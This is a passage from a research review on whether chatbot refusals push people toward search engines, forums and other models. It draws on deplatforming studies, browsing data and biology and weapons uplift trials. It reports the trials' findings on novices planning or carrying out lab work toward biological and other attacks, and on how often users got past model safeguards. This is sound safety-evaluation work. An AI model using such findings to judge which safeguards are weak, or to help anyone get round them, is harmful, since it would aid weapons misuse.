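| Platforms ban 101 influencers | Google and Wikipedia | The general public | Attention down 63% and 43% after a year |

Many of the differences between the studies' findings come from what the researchers measured. Over the same four months, the ban on The_Donald looks like a success if judged by the number of posts, but a failure if judged by the toxicity of the average post. None of the studies measured violence.

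A longer follow-up can also reverse a result. A study of Kiwi Farms that ended on September 20, 2022, would have found the forum inactive. By early October there were at least as many messages as before, counting those on Telegram, but at the end of the year the forum was half its former size. The influencers similarly attracted more attention in the month of the ban but much less a year later.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper that bans work best against casual attention, as when people come across a speaker's post among others they are reading. People who deliberately seek out a speaker or community will often follow it elsewhere. That would explain why banning a famous influencer from YouTube cuts public interest while closing Parler achieves little. But even committed members can become less active after a move. The most active quarter of the matched users from The_Donald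 posted only about a quarter as much afterward.

Kiwi Farms survived even though more companies acted against it than against any of the other targets. The number of companies that take part therefore matters less than the British piracy cases might suggest, where blocking dozens of sites worked better than blocking one. When courts blocked pirate sites, each user had to find a replacement alone, whereas the owner of Kiwi Farms needed to find only one company willing to carry the forum's traffic and could then tell users where to find it.

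### How far this applies to chatbots

A community is hard to move because its members have to move together. In late 2022, thousands of academics who disliked Elon Musk's changes to Twitter joined Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer, 2026) followed one group whose members had publicly listed their new accounts. In November 2022, 7,505 of them posted on Mastodon, but by the following October only 2,398 did. Most of those whose Twitter accounts the researchers could check had gone back to Twitter, and those with a large presence there were more likely to give up on Mastodon. The academics had wanted to leave and had organised the move, but Twitter was still open to them and had the larger audience.

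Even when everyone has to leave a platform at once, people tend to go where their friends are. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) reports that after a court suspended X (formerly Twitter) in Brazil, people joined its competitor Bluesky largely because others they knew had done so. Those who quickly found their old contacts there stayed active longer.

The fall in numbers when communities moved probably overstates how many people seeking instructions would give up after a chatbot refused them, because a search engine or another chatbot is just as useful to someone without friends or an audience there. The 13% figure for r/Incels, for example, partly reflects the difficulty of rebuilding a forum, which a lone user does not face.

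A lone user whom a chatbot refuses also has nobody to direct them elsewhere, and may not know which older source to trust or which other model would answer. Notices on Reddit gave members of r/The_Donald the address of their new site, and Kiwi Farms members could follow the owner's announcements. The lack of directions would matter less to someone in an online group that shares such advice. It also matters less as alternatives become better known, and nearly everyone already knows about search engines.

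A chatbot user has no followers, so AI companies cannot expect one of the main benefits of deplatforming. Banning an influencer keeps that person's posts from thousands of people who would have come across them by chance, whereas a chatbot's refusal withholds an answer from one person who deliberately asked for it. In the studies of banned speakers, deliberate attention was the hardest kind to reduce. The closest a chatbot comes to having a chance audience is when it introduces a dangerous idea that the user had not asked about. Preventing that could reduce harm without displacing much of it, because people are unlikely to look elsewhere for something that had not occurred to them.

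Moving can also change what people find. The_Donald's members became more hostile after moving from a site with outside moderators to one that their own community ran. Someone who goes from a chatbot to an extremist forum gains companions who may encourage an attack. The_Donald's example has little bearing on someone who goes to a textbook instead, because they join no community.

The studies also suggest that refusals and account bans may have different effects. In 2020 Reddit closed forums but let their users stay, and those users kept posting on Reddit with fewer slurs. Twitter removed people altogether, and those who went to Gettr relied on it heavily. A refusal is closer to Reddit's approach because the person can still use the chatbot for everything else, and so has less reason to set up another system. An account ban takes away the harmless uses too. It may still be the right response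 to someone who keeps returning to a dangerous project, but such a person resembles the core members of Kiwi Farms, about half of whom came back.

The owner of Kiwi Farms could restore the forum because he had a complete copy and needed only one company to carry it. A downloaded open-weight model is also a complete copy, and someone who runs it on their own computer does not need any company to carry it.

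## How people move between chatbots, search and forums

A chatbot's refusal will send people to search engines only if they treat the two as substitutes, at least for the refused question. Records of ordinary browsing suggest that they often do. But most of these records show people leaving search engines and forums for chatbots, while the critics' claim is about movement in the other direction.

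### From search engines to chatbots

Comscore, a market research company, records the desktop browsing of a large panel of American households. In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) used its data for 2022 and 2023 to follow people who started using ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Google's Bard. They dated adoption from the first of three consecutive weeks in which a person used a chatbot at least once. They compared the 2,041 adopters with people who had not yet adopted a chatbot but later did.

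Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose at first, probably because people who use a chatbot three weeks in a row are busy at their computers in those weeks. Adopters then searched about as much as they had before adopting until around the twentieth week. From then on they made 7.1 fewer searches a week, a fall of 21.7% from their earlier average of 32.7. Padilla and colleagues think people needed that time to learn which questions a chatbot answered well. The delay makes it harder to attribute the fall to whatever led people to adopt chatbots, such as a new job, because that would have had to leave their searching unchanged for months. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no change to about 14 fewer searches a week.

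| Kind of search | Weekly average before adoption | Change from week 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All searches | 32.7 | −22% |
| Containing a question word | 3.8 | −33% |
| Long | 6.6 | −37% |
| One or two words | 5.0 | −29% |
| A website's name plus other words | 1.5 | −27% |
| A website's name alone | 0.8 | −30%, not statistically significant |

The total fell by less than any of these categories because searches of medium length, the largest group, fell by only about 15%. Padilla and colleagues' best estimate is that searches for a website's name alone fell by 30%, about the same as for questions, but people made so few of these searches that the fall cannot be distinguished from zero. They conclude that these searches did not decline, which would make sense because most chatbots of the time gave no links. But there is much better evidence that people took their questions to chatbots than that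 they kept using Google to find websites.

Requests for dangerous instructions are usually questions, and people do use chatbots as a substitute for search when they have a question. This supports the critics' argument, as does the fact that people who adopted chatbots still made nearly four-fifths as many searches as before.

Chatbots have improved since 2023 and can now search the web. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) studied Comscore households from October 2024 to July 2025. They found that searches fell by about 39% between 20 and 30 weeks after a household adopted ChatGPT. They don't claim that ChatGPT caused the drop, because households choose when to adopt it.

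Their second comparison largely avoids that problem because users did not choose the date of the change. On February 5, 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Compared with people who had used Google's Gemini, these users used ChatGPT more afterwards, but their conventional searches showed no detectable change overall. Only households that had searched relatively little cut back, by 3.7 searches a week, or 36%. Heavier searchers' queries had more often led to social media and adult sites, and a chatbot can't replace a visit to those sites.

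Both studies also found more searching around the time of adoption, and Shi and colleagues report that *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) did too. One possible reason is that people use both channels more when they start a new project, such as looking for a job. Someone planning an attack might do the same, and would then have made some of the searches that follow a refusal anyway. A study that counted all of those searches as displacement would overestimate the switching share.

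### Forums after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, lost activity quickly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with four sites where ChatGPT was less of a rival. Two were programming sites for Russia and China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, and two were mathematics sites, whose questions ChatGPT then answered badly. Within six months, Stack Overflow had about 25% fewer posts than the comparison predicted. Both beginners and experts posted less, and readers' votes on posts hardly changed, so the site was not losing only its worst posts.

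A longer study found that basic questions declined most. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI system to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions from 2020 to 2025. Basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 7% three years after it, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. These are shares of a shrinking total, so the number of advanced questions may have fallen too. The result is compatible with the earlier finding about experts, because experts also ask easy questions when they use an unfamiliar tool.

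Fewer people now ask and answer beginner questions on Stack Overflow. If other technical forums have changed in the same way, novices who turn to them after a chatbot refuses will find less help than before. The remaining advanced discussions will be of little use to novices but may still help skilled people.

Smaller websites may be weakening as well. Padilla and colleagues found no clear change in adopters' visits to the 500 busiest sites, but their visits to the millions of sites that make up the least popular quarter of web traffic fell by about 42%. These sites could lose advertising income and close, though the study did not measure closures.

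Reddit has held up better than Stack Overflow, and Google's AI may have sent people to it. Since 2024, Google has placed AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many search results, with links to the sources. The summaries can cite ordinary Reddit communities but not those devoted to adult material. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compared 70,683 ordinary communities with 34,329 adult ones. After Google extended the summaries to more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the ordinary communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones. More than a quarter of that difference came from a decline in the adult communities, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that both groups would have changed alike without the expansion.

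The gain in comments was more than twice as large in communities that share opinions and personal experience as in those that mostly exchange facts. A year later, Google launched AI Mode worldwide, letting people ask its AI follow-up questions. The gain in the experience-based communities then shrank from about 17 extra comments a day to about five, roughly the same as in the factual ones. The gain had been steady in the months before the launch, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to AI Mode's conversational design.

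Reddit kept its users when Stack Overflow did not, probably because people go to Reddit for company as well as answers. People presumably go to extremist and suicide forums for company too, so these forums may have lost little of their appeal to people whom a chatbot refuses to answer, even if technical forums have become less helpful.

### AI answers on the search page

A person who leaves a chatbot for Google may still get an AI model's answer there. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites estimates that Google's AI summaries appear on about a fifth of results pages, but on 58% of queries phrased as questions. They also appear on 46% of queries with at least seven words, compared with 9.5% of one-word queries. A refused question retyped into Google is therefore the kind of query most likely to produce a summary, unless Google withholds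 summaries on that subject.

Many people read no further than the AI summary in search results. The Pew Research Center tracked almost 70,000 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of those without one, UCLA Anderson Review reports. The two groups of searches may have differed in other ways, but Zhang and colleagues cite a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which the summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

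Chatbots now also serve as search engines. In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". According to Shi and colleagues, OpenAI reported that November that the number of ChatGPT requests that trigger a web search had reached a fifth of Google's search volume. People still go on to the sources less often from ChatGPT than from Google. In the Comscore data, a recorded visit to an outside website accompanied 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries.

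Saying that something is "on Google anyway" can now mean either that Google's AI will answer the question or that Google links to pages with the information. If Google's AI answers a question that another company's chatbot refused, the person may have lost very little. If Google shows only links, the person has to find the right pages and put the answer together, as people did before chatbots. Google can apply different rules to its AI summaries and its ordinary results. For example, it lists adult Reddit communities in the results but keeps them out of the summaries. How much harm a refusal by ChatGPT or Claude prevents therefore depends partly on what Google allows its own AI to answer. The summaries also complicate experiments, so some researchers turn them off for volunteers who are supposed to work without AI.

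### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on privacy grounds on April 1, 2023, and lifted the block late that month. The block let researchers see what people do when they lose a chatbot they already use. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with users in Austria and France. The study covered more than 8,000 people.

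Among programmers who listed a company or other organisation, the chance of releasing finished software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Releases were rare to begin with, at 2.4% of days. The other measures of these programmers' work did not change significantly. Programmers who listed no organisation showed no effect.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) have since replaced their earlier result with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which added Spain to the comparison, covered more than 36,000 users and counted more kinds of work. They found no significant change in Italian programmers' overall output, although the programmers closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and other tasks). For two working days, less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely than expected to record some productive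 work, and project owners accepted more of these programmers' proposed changes.

Losing ChatGPT may have helped beginners because it had been giving them faulty code whose errors they couldn't spot, or because it had been distracting them. If the first explanation is right, this is an example of an older method working better than AI. We can't infer much from this result about what beginners would lose today, since the models of 2023 were far weaker at programming than today's.

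Some Italians tried to get back to ChatGPT. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on a 100-point scale, according to the 2023 paper, and over the week they averaged 21 points higher. Use of one type of connection to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, rose by just under 10%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. Like the people who kept using Instagram after China blocked it, these Italians wanted the service they had lost. A VPN could restore it because the block depended on the user's country. A chatbot usually refuses the same requests whatever country the user is in, so someone who has been refused is more likely to need a different channel.

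The Italian data can't show how many people moved to a different channel, because they cover GitHub, Tor and searches about VPNs, but not visits to Stack Overflow or searches on other subjects. GitHub's AI coding assistant, Copilot, also stayed available, so programmers could have switched to it and appeared in the data to be working without AI.

A later interruption could provide a better test of where people go. Anthropic's two most advanced models were unavailable between June 12 and July 1, 2026, while rival chatbots and search engines stayed available. Researchers with browsing records could compare people who had relied on those models with users of other companies' chatbots before, during and after the interruption. Extra Google searches would suggest that people moved to an older channel, while extra use of ChatGPT or open-weight models would suggest that they moved to another AI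 model. The second seems much more likely, because another chatbot is the closer substitute. However, losing a whole model gives people more reason to move than a single refusal does.

### After a refusal

None of these studies identifies people whom a chatbot had refused. Comscore's records can show that a household opened ChatGPT and then searched on Google, but not what anyone typed to the chatbot or what it replied. Shi and colleagues point out that when a ChatGPT session leads to no other website, the person may have got a satisfactory answer or abandoned the task. Researchers therefore cannot use these records to distinguish people who gave up after a refusal from people who got what they wanted. The records also consist overwhelmingly of ordinary activity, such as homework, shopping and programming, and people with dangerous questions may behave differently.

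Records that followed the same person from a refusal to a search engine would not by themselves measure the switching share, because some people would have searched anyway. A fairer comparison is between users before and after a company tightens a filter, when its chatbot starts refusing some harmless questions it used to answer. If people who ask those questions after the change go on to search more than people who asked them the week before, the difference estimates how many switch because of the refusal. Google runs both a chatbot and a search engine, so it may be able to make this comparison with its own records.

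Suicide and self-harm need a separate study, because researchers can learn almost nothing about a brief crisis from a change in search habits that takes 20 weeks to appear. They could not responsibly give a random half of people in crisis an answer about methods, but a company could vary how its chatbot refuses, such as whether it gives only a helpline number or also keeps talking. Researchers could then track whether people who had agreed to take part went on to search for a method, visit a forum or contact the helpline.

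## Experiments comparing AI users with internet users

Randomised trials can show whether Google is useful to people who leave a chatbot for it, whereas browsing records show only that they switched. The trials let some volunteers use both AI and the internet and restrict the rest to the internet. The restricted group stands in for people whom every chatbot has refused and who have all switched to older channels, so the gap between the two groups' results shows how much those people lose by switching.

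These trials cannot show how many people would switch from AI to the internet, because the researchers decide which one each participant uses. They may also overstate how much a refusal hinders someone, since a person refused by a chatbot can still ask it harmless questions, while the internet groups could not use it at all.

### The first trials

The earliest test had no internet group at all. In a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, students who were not scientists questioned chatbots and got information that could help someone misuse biology. They might have found the same things on Google, but the exercise had no way of telling. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, review this exercise and the controlled trials that followed it. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

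In a 2024 RAND study, 15 small teams planned a biological attack, some using AI and the internet and others using only the internet. Experts' ratings of how workable the plans were did not differ significantly between the two groups. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. The AI teams used public versions of models from the summer of 2023, which sometimes refused to help.

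In 2024, OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions on 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, compared with the internet alone. The gains were not statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made.

Anthropic's trial of Claude 3 also found no significant uplift. It split 30 experts into three arms: one used the ordinary model, one used a version trained only to be helpful, and one had only the internet. With about ten people per arm, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. But its design suits the question of displacement better than most later ones, because comparing the two models shows what the refusals withheld, and the internet arm shows what people could have found without either model.

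### Eight weeks in a laboratory

This early work tested only written answers and plans, which models soon became very good at producing. The AI evaluation group METR (2026) recounts that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But nobody knew what a beginner could do with such answers in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biology or a related science, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

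The five tasks together used harmless materials to imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their own supplies from a list that included unnecessary items. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to the AI group, which could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with their safety filters turned off. The other 76 could use search engines, YouTube, scientific databases and online textbooks. They could read forums but not post questions, and the researchers blocked chatbots, AI summaries in search results, email and messaging apps.

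The preregistered main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did so. The table gives the success rates for each task. Most of these percentages are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
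| Measuring out small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The benefit of AI was clearest in cell culture, which means keeping living cells healthy over several weeks. AI users succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among everyone who enrolled (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, where 80% of AI users and 63% of internet users succeeded.

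The result, 5.2% of AI users completing the core tasks against 6.6% of internet users, is weak evidence for the critics because the trial was too small for tasks this hard. Its designers had expected 40% of AI users and 19% of internet users to succeed, while outside experts and practised forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so AI could have helped a good deal without the main measure showing it.

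Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered. The interval is also so wide that, under the averted-harm formula with everyone switching to older channels, a control would prevent 62% of the harm at the top of the interval and increase it by 35% at the bottom.

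Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of AI users than internet users reached every step except the final one in molecular cloning. More AI users also began each task, presumably because a chatbot could tell them what the goal meant and what to order. That may matter more outside a trial, because the internet users had hourly pay and a bonus to keep them working while they figured out how to start, and an attacker who switches from a chatbot to a search engine has neither.

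### Videos, searches and wrong answers

People with AI still used the internet, though they made fewer web searches than the internet group. They sent the chatbots an average of 23 messages a day. When Hong and colleagues asked at the end what had helped, both groups named YouTube more often than anything else, including any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells without contaminating them may teach more than reading about it. This finding supports the critics, because people whom a chatbot refuses can still use YouTube.

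AI as a whole could still have been more popular than YouTube, because the AI users divided their praise among several models. They also used chatbots more than any single website. Internet users who searched YouTube more tended to do better at cell culture, but the association was not quite statistically significant.

Heavier use of the chatbots did not predict success either. Scores on a nonverbal reasoning test were a better predictor, and a person's odds of succeeding at cell culture nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in score. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users lost some confidence in the chatbots, while the internet users became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped them.

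Some of that disappointment arose because the chatbots gave wrong advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks. It looked at molecular cloning, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer before joining them at the bench. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as requesting the correct ones, but many had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

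If so, poor lab technique was a smaller obstacle than the original result suggested, and bad advice was a larger one. The 41% calls for some caution, because people who chose the correct materials may also have been better at lab work. It also covers only the AI group. Internet users, who had no chatbot to mislead them, requested correct materials about as often and completed the task slightly more often. On this task, then, switching from a 2025 chatbot to a search engine would not have measurably reduced someone's performance.

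*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. An early version also ran into bad advice, as a chatbot that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers switched to a text model, ChatGPT o1, and asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group. A second attempt added one success to each group. (The paper gives the internet group's final total as three, but its own counts add up to two.) Staff also helped anyone who got stuck. The results point in the same direction as Active Site's pooled estimate, but with only five people in each group,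 one different outcome would change them substantially.

### Questions answered at a computer

The largest advantage for AI comes from a study of "in silico" tasks, which are done on a computer rather than in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology questions and computing problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The study came from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. It reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

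The 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, because its interval is for an odds ratio and the accuracy figures fit. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as many correct answers. The averted-harm formula needs a ratio of success rates, so 3.4 is the better figure to use. If everyone switches, using 3.4 lowers the share of harm averted from 76% to about 71%. Novices with AI still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong, which may matter more than the choice of ratio.

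AI users often scored much higher than internet users on individual tests. On a test of practical virology, AI users scored 28% and internet users 5%. On a test about human pathogens, the scores were 41% and 10%. AI users also outscored experts on both tests, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

AI gave no advantage on only one test, a long virology design problem. Internet users scored 58% and AI users 53%, a difference too small to show that either group did better. The researchers had given participants the scientific paper that the task was based on, and they suspect that this left participants with mostly reading to do instead of searching. If they are right, much of AI's help on the other tests was in finding and recognising the right material. A chatbot's refusal would then be a large obstacle for someone who has to look for the right document and a small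 one for someone who already has it. The evidence for this is thin, because the AI models did not receive the paper and sometimes refused to help, and the instructions given to the participants using them accidentally left out a required section.

The study has other weaknesses. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the question sets, alternating between AI and the internet, and another 47 with programming experience typically did one computing task each. They wrote many thousands of words, but there were only 57 of them. Everyone knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions posted online. But an effect this large on seven of the eight sets is unlikely to be due to chance.

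Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Many of the questions would have been reasonable for a biology student to ask, so this doesn't show how the safeguards would respond to an open request for a weapon. The researchers suggest that a plausible but misleading answer may deter determined users better than a refusal, but they did not assign users to receive one or the other and compare what those users did next.

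AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49%, while the AI-assisted novices scored 25%. The novices evidently ignored good answers or prompted the models poorly. As people get better at using AI, the difference in performance between them and internet users could grow even if the models stayed the same.

### Attack plans

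In other trials, participants write a plan and experts judge it. Anthropic ran one in 2025 before releasing Claude Opus 4. Eight to ten people in each group planned how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Gupta and colleagues, people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Opus 4 partly because of this result. The Opus 4 ratio is in line with Amodei's remark about doubling or tripling the likelihood of success.

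However, 2.53 is a ratio of marks for written plans. It does not measure how much more likely the plans were to work, because one serious mistake can ruin an otherwise correct plan. The groups were also so small that a few unusually good or bad participants could have changed the ratio substantially, and Gupta and colleagues give no margin of error for it. A separate laboratory trial by Anthropic, with eight people, found no evidence of uplift.

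Gupta and colleagues' own study, carried out for Amazon and published in July 2026, was much larger and covered four kinds of weapon. They invited more than 7,000 people and had 527 usable participants. Except in the nuclear part, participants had to have some relevant education, such as one college course, but not a degree in the subject. One group planned an attack with an unreleased AI model from the start, and another used only a conventional search engine. A third group planned for a day without AI, then improved the same plans with AI in a second session. Technical experts and specialists in terrorism and security rated the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

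The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if AI raised a rating by at least a tenth of its scale and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for the number of ratings. The uplift also had to appear both when people used AI from the start and when they used it to improve an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met these criteria. AI made no material difference to biological or nuclear plans. It improved some practical aspects of existing chemical plans, but not their science.

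These results support the critics more than anything else in the trials. In the chemical part, experts rated the model's instruction in 69% of cases as equal to that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. Yet people with only a search engine wrote plans of similar scientific quality to those of people who used the model. An excellent answer can therefore add little to what a person would have found anyway, and a company that judges a dangerous answer only by its quality will overestimate how much its filters achieve.

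The same results also show that "no material uplift" does not mean "no uplift". A rule this strict is bound to miss some real effects, particularly with about 45 people in each group. The result also depends on which experts judge the plans. Technical experts gave the radiological plans written with AI from the start a 28% chance of delivering the weapon, and the plans that people had revised with AI only 17%. Security specialists ranked them in the opposite order, at 21% and 28%.

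After the radiological result, Amazon trained the model further on examples of the problem and updated its content filter. In follow-up testing, the model no longer exceeded any of the study's thresholds. This is the closest these trials come to a before-and-after test of an AI misuse control, and it suggests that restrictions can bring users of a guarded model down towards the level of people with a search engine. However, Amazon was testing its own product, and the result shows only that the remaining difference between the groups was below the threshold, not that it disappeared.

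### Why the results range from nothing to fourfold

| Trial | Participants | What the researchers scored | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Completed laboratory work | 1.42 times the success rate, uncertain |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Correct answers | About 3.4 times the success rate |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 in each group | Written plans | 2.53 times the marks |
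| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with little training | Written plans | Material uplift for one weapon type of four |

The kind of work explains much of the range in results. A chatbot can supply a complete written answer, which the novice only has to recognise and copy down. In a laboratory the novice has to carry the answer out, and a mistake at any point can spoil everything that follows. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise concludes from the Active Site and Scale AI results that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Some results don't fit this pattern, though. AI helped most with cell culture, which is physical, and not at all with choosing DNA for the cloning task, which people did on a computer.

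The same effect can look large or small depending on how researchers express it. A rise from 2% to 8% is fourfold, but it would fail Amazon's test because it is only six percentage points. A rise from 50% to 65% would pass, although the ratio is only 1.3. A small gain can produce a large ratio when the internet group scores very low, as it did on Scale AI's questions.

Time limits probably matter too. In the Active Site trial, half of the AI users had succeeded at cell culture by about day 31 and half of the internet users by about day 45. A head start like this looks like a difference in ability in a test that lasts a day or two, but over two months the slower group has time to catch up. An attacker prepared to spend a year on a project has longer than any of these participants had, so the short trials may exaggerate how much a refusal would hinder such a person. They would exaggerate it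 less for someone who loses interest after a week.

Results also differ with participants' expertise, but not in the way Amodei's argument about unskilled attackers would suggest. OpenAI's experts gained more from GPT-4 than its students did. Anthropic reported in 2025 that PhD-level biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 did 1.97 times as well on a virus-reconstruction problem as those with only the internet, and in 2026 that experts with Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.64 on a planning task, compared with 0.37 without it. The review explains that people with some training can ask more precise questions and tell when an answer is wrong. That fits Kuhn's view that skilled people lose something when a chatbot refuses. But none of these comparisons had novices and experts do the same laboratory work, where novices have the most to learn.

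The models dated from 2023 to 2026, and even within a single trial, Opus 4 users scored well above Sonnet 4 users. Safeguards also varied. Active Site's models had no filters, so its AI group's results show roughly what people could do with an unguarded model. RAND's teams encountered refusals, so they may have missed some of the help that controls are meant to withhold.

All of these trials concern biology or weapons meant to cause mass casualties. None tests whether AI helps someone carry out a shooting, build a simple bomb or harm themselves. The instructions for those acts are shorter and need less interpretation, so AI's advantage over an ordinary search is probably smaller, but the figures 1.42 and 3.4 are not estimates of that advantage.

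### Newer models

The two most informative trials of novices, Active Site's and Scale AI's, mainly used models from the first half of 2025, which are now far behind the newest ones. On the biology questions that Scale AI took from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard general test, the best model working alone scored 21%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the whole test. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the newer model could use tools and answered questions on every subject, but the improvement is clearly large.

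Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled Active Site's participants. They also handled badly written questions, the kind a novice is likely to ask, much better than the older models did. Both changes suggest that repeating the trial with these models would show a larger advantage for AI. Nobody has published a repeat, so how much larger is a guess, and better advice would not teach anyone to handle cells.

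The work published since then does not fill the gap. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the AI company Reflection described a planning trial that compared novices using its Beam model with novices using a rival model, Kimi K3. It concluded that neither model offered material uplift. Such a comparison can show what someone would gain or lose by switching between the two models, but not what they would lose by going back to the internet, because nobody in the trial was restricted to it. The sample was also small and included one extreme result. Reflection's laboratory trials are still at an early stage.

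In the same month, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks that test whether AI can interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that older tests rely on tidy images chosen for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. Using raw data makes BioBasicsBench more realistic than many written tests, but it doesn't measure how well people perform with the AI's help. The UK AI Security Institute has studied people in laboratories, but Hong and colleagues list its work among earlier studies that were very small, short or both.

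With a larger uplift, a person whom a chatbot refuses would lose more by switching to older channels, because search engines and textbooks have not improved nearly as fast. But the danger would not rise in proportion. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the Active Site trial found that AI multiplied novices' success by five. The increase in risk is presumably smaller than the increase in success because an attack takes more than laboratory skill.

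## How the choice of baseline changes the answer

How much risk an AI model adds depends on what people would use instead. A chatbot may be far more helpful than printed books but hardly more helpful than a rival chatbot, and its maker could truthfully report either result. The choice of baseline matters especially for displacement, because it implies a guess about where a person goes after a refusal. Anyone who measures a model against Google is assuming that blocked people will use Google, while a comparison with a free model without safeguards assumes that they will find that model and manage to run it.

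### Six steps for measuring marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues designed their 2024 procedure for open-weight models, but its six steps suit any AI system:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the defences that exist without the model, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence of what the model adds, given that risk and those defences.
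5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

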